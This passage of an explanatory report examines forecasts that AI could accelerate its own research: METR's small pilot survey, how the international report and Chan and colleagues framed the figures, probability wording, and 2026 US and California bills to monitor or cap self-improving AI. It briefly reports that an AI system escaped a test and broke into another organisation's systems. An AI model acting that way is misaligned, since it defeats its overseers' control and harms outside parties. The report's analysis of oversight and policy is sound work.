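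With so few people, replacing one participant can change the median substantially. The median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth highest. If the answers were 2, 5, 10, 15, 25, 40, 60 and 80%, the median would be 20%. Replacing the person who answered 2% with someone who answered 50% would raise it to 32.5%. On several questions, the actual participants' answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. METR also says that its AI forecasters do not represent AI experts in general, and that some participants seem to have understood the terms differently.

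It may also be impossible to find out who was right. No single benchmark can compare models as different as those of 2018 and 2028, so METR's definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who judge each model's economic value. METR calls the results only "suggestive evidence".

### What reached the international report

Bengio and colleagues give the pilot three sentences in their chapter on what AI might be able to do by 2030. They keep the most important numbers and drop most of what a reader would need to interpret them:

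| In the pilot | In the international report |
|---|---|
| Eight AI forecasters and ten superforecasters | A "pilot study", with no sample size |
| Before 2029 | "the next few years" |
| Growth in effective compute | "advancement" |
| 20% and 8% | 20% and "only 8%" |
| 20.5% and 18%, if AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | 18%, attributed to "forecasters" |
| Over 18% and under 0.5% for extreme events | Not mentioned alongside the other figures |

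Bengio and colleagues give estimates of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters, then write that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%". Only the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%. The experts' median stayed almost the same, at 20.5%, but Bengio and colleagues omit that figure, so readers may think that everyone regards month-long projects as a decisive sign.

Omitting the extreme events is more serious. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 2.5 for the chance of acceleration, but by a factor of at least 36 for the chance of extreme effects. A minister deciding how much to spend on preparation needs to know about the disagreement over extreme effects at least as much as the one over acceleration.

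Bengio and colleagues also add their own caution. They discuss the pilot among the bottlenecks that might slow progress, say that experts disagree, and describe the current evidence on AI-assisted research as mixed. They then warn that if each advance makes the next one easier, "decades of progress could happen in years". They give no probability for this possibility, although they do give one for the much less dramatic threefold acceleration.

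The executive summary's section on the pace of progress includes none of these numbers. It says that progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, so a minister who reads only the summary learns little about which to expect. A minister who reads the chapter might tell colleagues that experts see a one-in-five chance of AI progress tripling in speed, and would probably assume that the panel had many more than eight people.

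Bengio and colleagues had to cover the whole field of AI safety in one volume, and they did keep the word "pilot". But they left out the sample size, which would have taken only a few more words. The figures also go out of date quickly. The forecasters answered in 2025, and the international report had been out for nine months when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

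### "Preliminary evidence"

Chan and colleagues wrote their September 2026 paper to persuade policymakers to act, whereas the international report makes no specific recommendations. The paper's 22 signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Bengio also chairs the international report, and several other signatories worked on it, so agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

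The abstract says "preliminary evidence suggests" that automating AI research could compress years of advances into months or less. The paper grades the evidence on each factor that might slow this acceleration. The data on diminishing returns are limited but favour rapid acceleration. The evidence is mixed on compute and indirect on tasks that are hard to automate, and there is no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. This grading is more useful to officials than one general caveat because it shows them where more data would help.

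Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion "could" happen, but not how likely it is. Two of the signatories, Eth and Davidson, had earlier put the chance at 30–60% if hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes. Perhaps the 22 signatories, with such different employers, could not agree on a number. Without one, readers cannot tell whether "could" means a 5% chance or a 60% chance.

The main text gives a precise speed, the tenfold acceleration within about a year and a half of full automation. It says the uncertainty is substantial, but the intervals for r are in an endnote. An official who skims the paper could therefore remember how fast an explosion would be without knowing whether one is likely.

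The case for urgency depends more on how much is at stake than on how likely an explosion is. Chan and colleagues set three priorities:

1. Governments should find out how far companies have automated their research. Besides requiring reports, they could have independent evaluators test AI systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.
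2. They should develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, such as limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, options to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and methods of verifying international agreements.
3. They should prepare society to adapt, with emergency plans, medical countermeasures against AI-enabled biological threats, and safeguards that stop any branch of government or company from using AI to escape the usual checks on its power.

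They also warn that governments could misuse such powers, for example by slowing research at every company except a favoured one.

The indicators they want companies to report serve three purposes:

| Purpose | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Judging how likely an explosion is | How far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes limit progress; how spending divides among staff, experiment compute and compute for AI workers |
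| Noticing that one has begun | The share of research contributions that AI produces; the pace of progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency |
| Judging whether people are still in control | How the company decides to use AI more widely in its research; where AI influences high-stakes decisions and who oversees it; incidents involving internal systems |

Existing rules, including California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, either do not adequately cover the use of AI inside companies or do not specify what to report. Better data could settle some disputes among forecasters. For example, yearly figures for experiment compute would show how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from added compute.

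However, the list includes no thresholds for action, and Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work. If a company reported that AI now produced 40% of its research contributions, officials would still have to decide whether that was a reason to act.

### How readers turn words into numbers

Intelligence agencies have long known that words such as "could" and "plausible" mean different things to different people. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers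 ranged from 20-to-80 odds to 80-to-20 odds.

Agencies and scientific bodies have since tried to standardize the meanings of such words. US intelligence agencies now define "very unlikely" as 5–20% and "unlikely" as 20–45%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10% and "unlikely" for anything up to 33%. METR describes a threefold acceleration as "plausible but unlikely" based on both the 20% and the 8% probabilities. On the IPCC's scale, 8% is "very unlikely", and neither scale assigns a probability to "plausible".

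Readers can misinterpret probability terms even when a report defines them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked more than 200 people what such terms meant in sentences from an IPCC report. Even with the IPCC's definitions available, they tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than it intended. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentences gave the numbers beside the words. This evidence supports Bengio and colleagues' decision to print 20% and 8% in the text.

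The IPCC also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. "Preliminary evidence" describes confidence, but readers may take it to mean that an intelligence explosion is improbable. Weak evidence can support a high probability as easily as a low one. A clearer sentence would give a probability range and say how little evidence supports it.

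Some evidence suggests that expert bodies understate dramatic changes. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by late this century, but it left out possible rapid changes in ice flow because it could not yet model them well. Its next assessment raised the range to 26 to 82 centimetres, mainly because ice modelling had improved.

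Intelligence analysts also lean towards caution, but this does not always make their forecasts less dramatic. Mandel and Barnes, in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), checked more than 1,500 Canadian intelligence forecasts and found that analysts were accurate but underconfident. Their probabilities were too close to 50%, so they understated the chances of likely events and overstated the chances of unlikely ones.

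The international report may be similarly cautious, since reviewers from governments, universities and AI companies all commented on it. Leaving out a feedback loop because nobody can yet measure it would resemble the IPCC's decision about ice. But AI forecasters have no long track record. The AI Futures Project's model gave too low a chance of the speed-up that METR found in November 2026, while a scenario by the same authors had predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Officials therefore can't correct for the bias by adding a few points to every estimate.

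### Four ways to brief a minister

An adviser with one page to fill could use a multiplier, a probability, a scenario or a list of warning signs.

| Format | Example | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | AI is improving twice as fast | The size of the change | What is being measured, the cause, and whether the pace will last |
| Probability | A 20% chance of a threefold acceleration | How seriously to take the possibility | Who answered, and what would follow |
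| Scenario | By 2030 AI can do the work of a remote employee | What the change would look like and how it could happen | How likely it is |
| Warning signs | AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | What to watch for | How much time would be left to act |

Multipliers are the easiest estimates to remember and to misuse. METR's doubling applies only to one company's models on well-specified tasks. A minister who hears only "twice as fast" may apply it to all of AI and project it a decade ahead.

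A probability is the most useful format for deciding how much to spend. Suppose preparation costs £1 billion and would prevent all the damage from a threefold acceleration. At one group of forecasters' estimate of a 20% chance, preparation is worth the money if the damage would exceed £5 billion. At the other group's estimate of 8%, the damage would have to exceed £12.5 billion. The two groups would therefore give different advice only if the damage lay between those figures. But they disagree about the damage, so a minister would have to ask them about that too.

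Scenarios help officials plan for events they might otherwise find hard to imagine. The international report includes four from the OECD, in which progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the fourth, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, partly because it increasingly contributes to its own development. Each scenario has a historical parallel. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft levelled off after 1960, while DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but give no probabilities, so many readers will probably assume that each has about a one-in-four chance.

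A government can agree on a plan now and act on it when a warning sign appears, but the sign can come too late. METR found the doubling at Anthropic while AI was still mainly helping people with their research, so a government waiting for AI to outperform researchers on month-long projects would have missed it. A sign can also be useless because everyone expects it, as with RE-Bench.

The formats work better together and can be combined in little space. An adviser could write that in 2025 eight AI forecasters gave a 20% chance that progress would triple in speed by the end of 2028, that ten generalist forecasters gave an 8% chance, and that the generalists would raise their estimate to 18% if AI outperformed researchers on month-long projects. The adviser could add in one more sentence that the groups disagreed far more about the consequences.

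### From forecasts to bills

In the second half of 2026, US lawmakers began to write proposals aimed specifically at AI that improves AI. The mildest, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only collect information. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it the month after an AI system escaped from a test and broke into another organisation's systems. According to Whitesides's office, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would track how well AI systems develop their successors. Federal evaluators with testing agreements could also ask companies how much work AI completes without human review and how the companies estimated this.

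*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. That would give officials some of the data that Chan and colleagues want, along with the methods behind the data. The methods matter because a company's own AI may be grading the work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a similar framework in October.

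Other lawmakers want bans. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would also prohibit systems with certain "precursor characteristics", including the ability to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

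Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act targets the feedback loop more directly. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory. Khanna based the proposal on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, rather than on requests from AI executives.

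A ban on self-improvement has to define when self-improvement begins. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, so if any AI contribution to a successor counts, every one of them is already doing what the proposed law would prohibit. A definition limited to research with no human involvement would let a company comply by keeping a few people to approve the AI's plans.

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, largely avoids this problem by limiting the resources that go into the loop. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026. News outlets described it and its accompanying bills differently. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) refers to a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, while Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a cap on the share of computing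 power companies may devote to it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the cap covers all compute for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents, whether people or AI systems direct the work. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

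Greenblatt's preferred formula gives a rough estimate of the cap's effect. If the cap halved a company's experiment compute and left its research labour unchanged, software progress would run at about 73% of its former speed. If research labour also halved, because the company could run fewer AI agents, software progress would run at half its former speed. But the cap is a percentage of total compute, so a company that doubled its total compute could double its research compute and still comply. California's emergency services office would review the limits every quarter and could tighten them in response.

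SB 27 would also lengthen the generation time. After changing a frontier model's weights, a developer would have to wait a set period before using the model to automate its own research, though it could still train, test and sell the model during that time. If each generation now takes three months and the delay added two, there would be about seven generations in three years instead of twelve. Chan and colleagues suggest continuing to improve the same model as a way around long training runs, but each change to the weights would restart the waiting period.

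The bill targets two of the factors that forecasters think could slow the loop, and this is probably intentional. Lifland and colleagues advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's co-sponsors, and say they are excited about the bill's potential to slow AI development. They know its design well but are not neutral judges of it.

Forecasters seem to have influenced these proposals more through their advice and explanations of how the loop works than through their numbers. Neither Whitesides' announcement nor Sanders and Casar's summary gives a probability or a multiplier. Whitesides and Harrigan cite the escape from the test and the petition on pacing AI, which more than 1,300 AI company employees had signed by then. Khanna speaks of "a civilizational extinction risk" without saying how large it is.

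A law needs a measure that inspectors can check. A company's accounts show how much compute it used for research, but nobody can directly observe a progress multiplier. Estimates of the multiplier still matter for deciding how strict a law should be. The Institute for Progress, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but says the resulting acceleration is less well understood. It favours some preparation now, partly because a political backlash could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, considers the danger urgent enough for Congress to create a joint committee on it.

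Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The override would last for three years after the act takes effect, but nobody has formally introduced the draft. SB 27's limits would begin on April 1, 2027, if California passes the bill and Congress does not override it.
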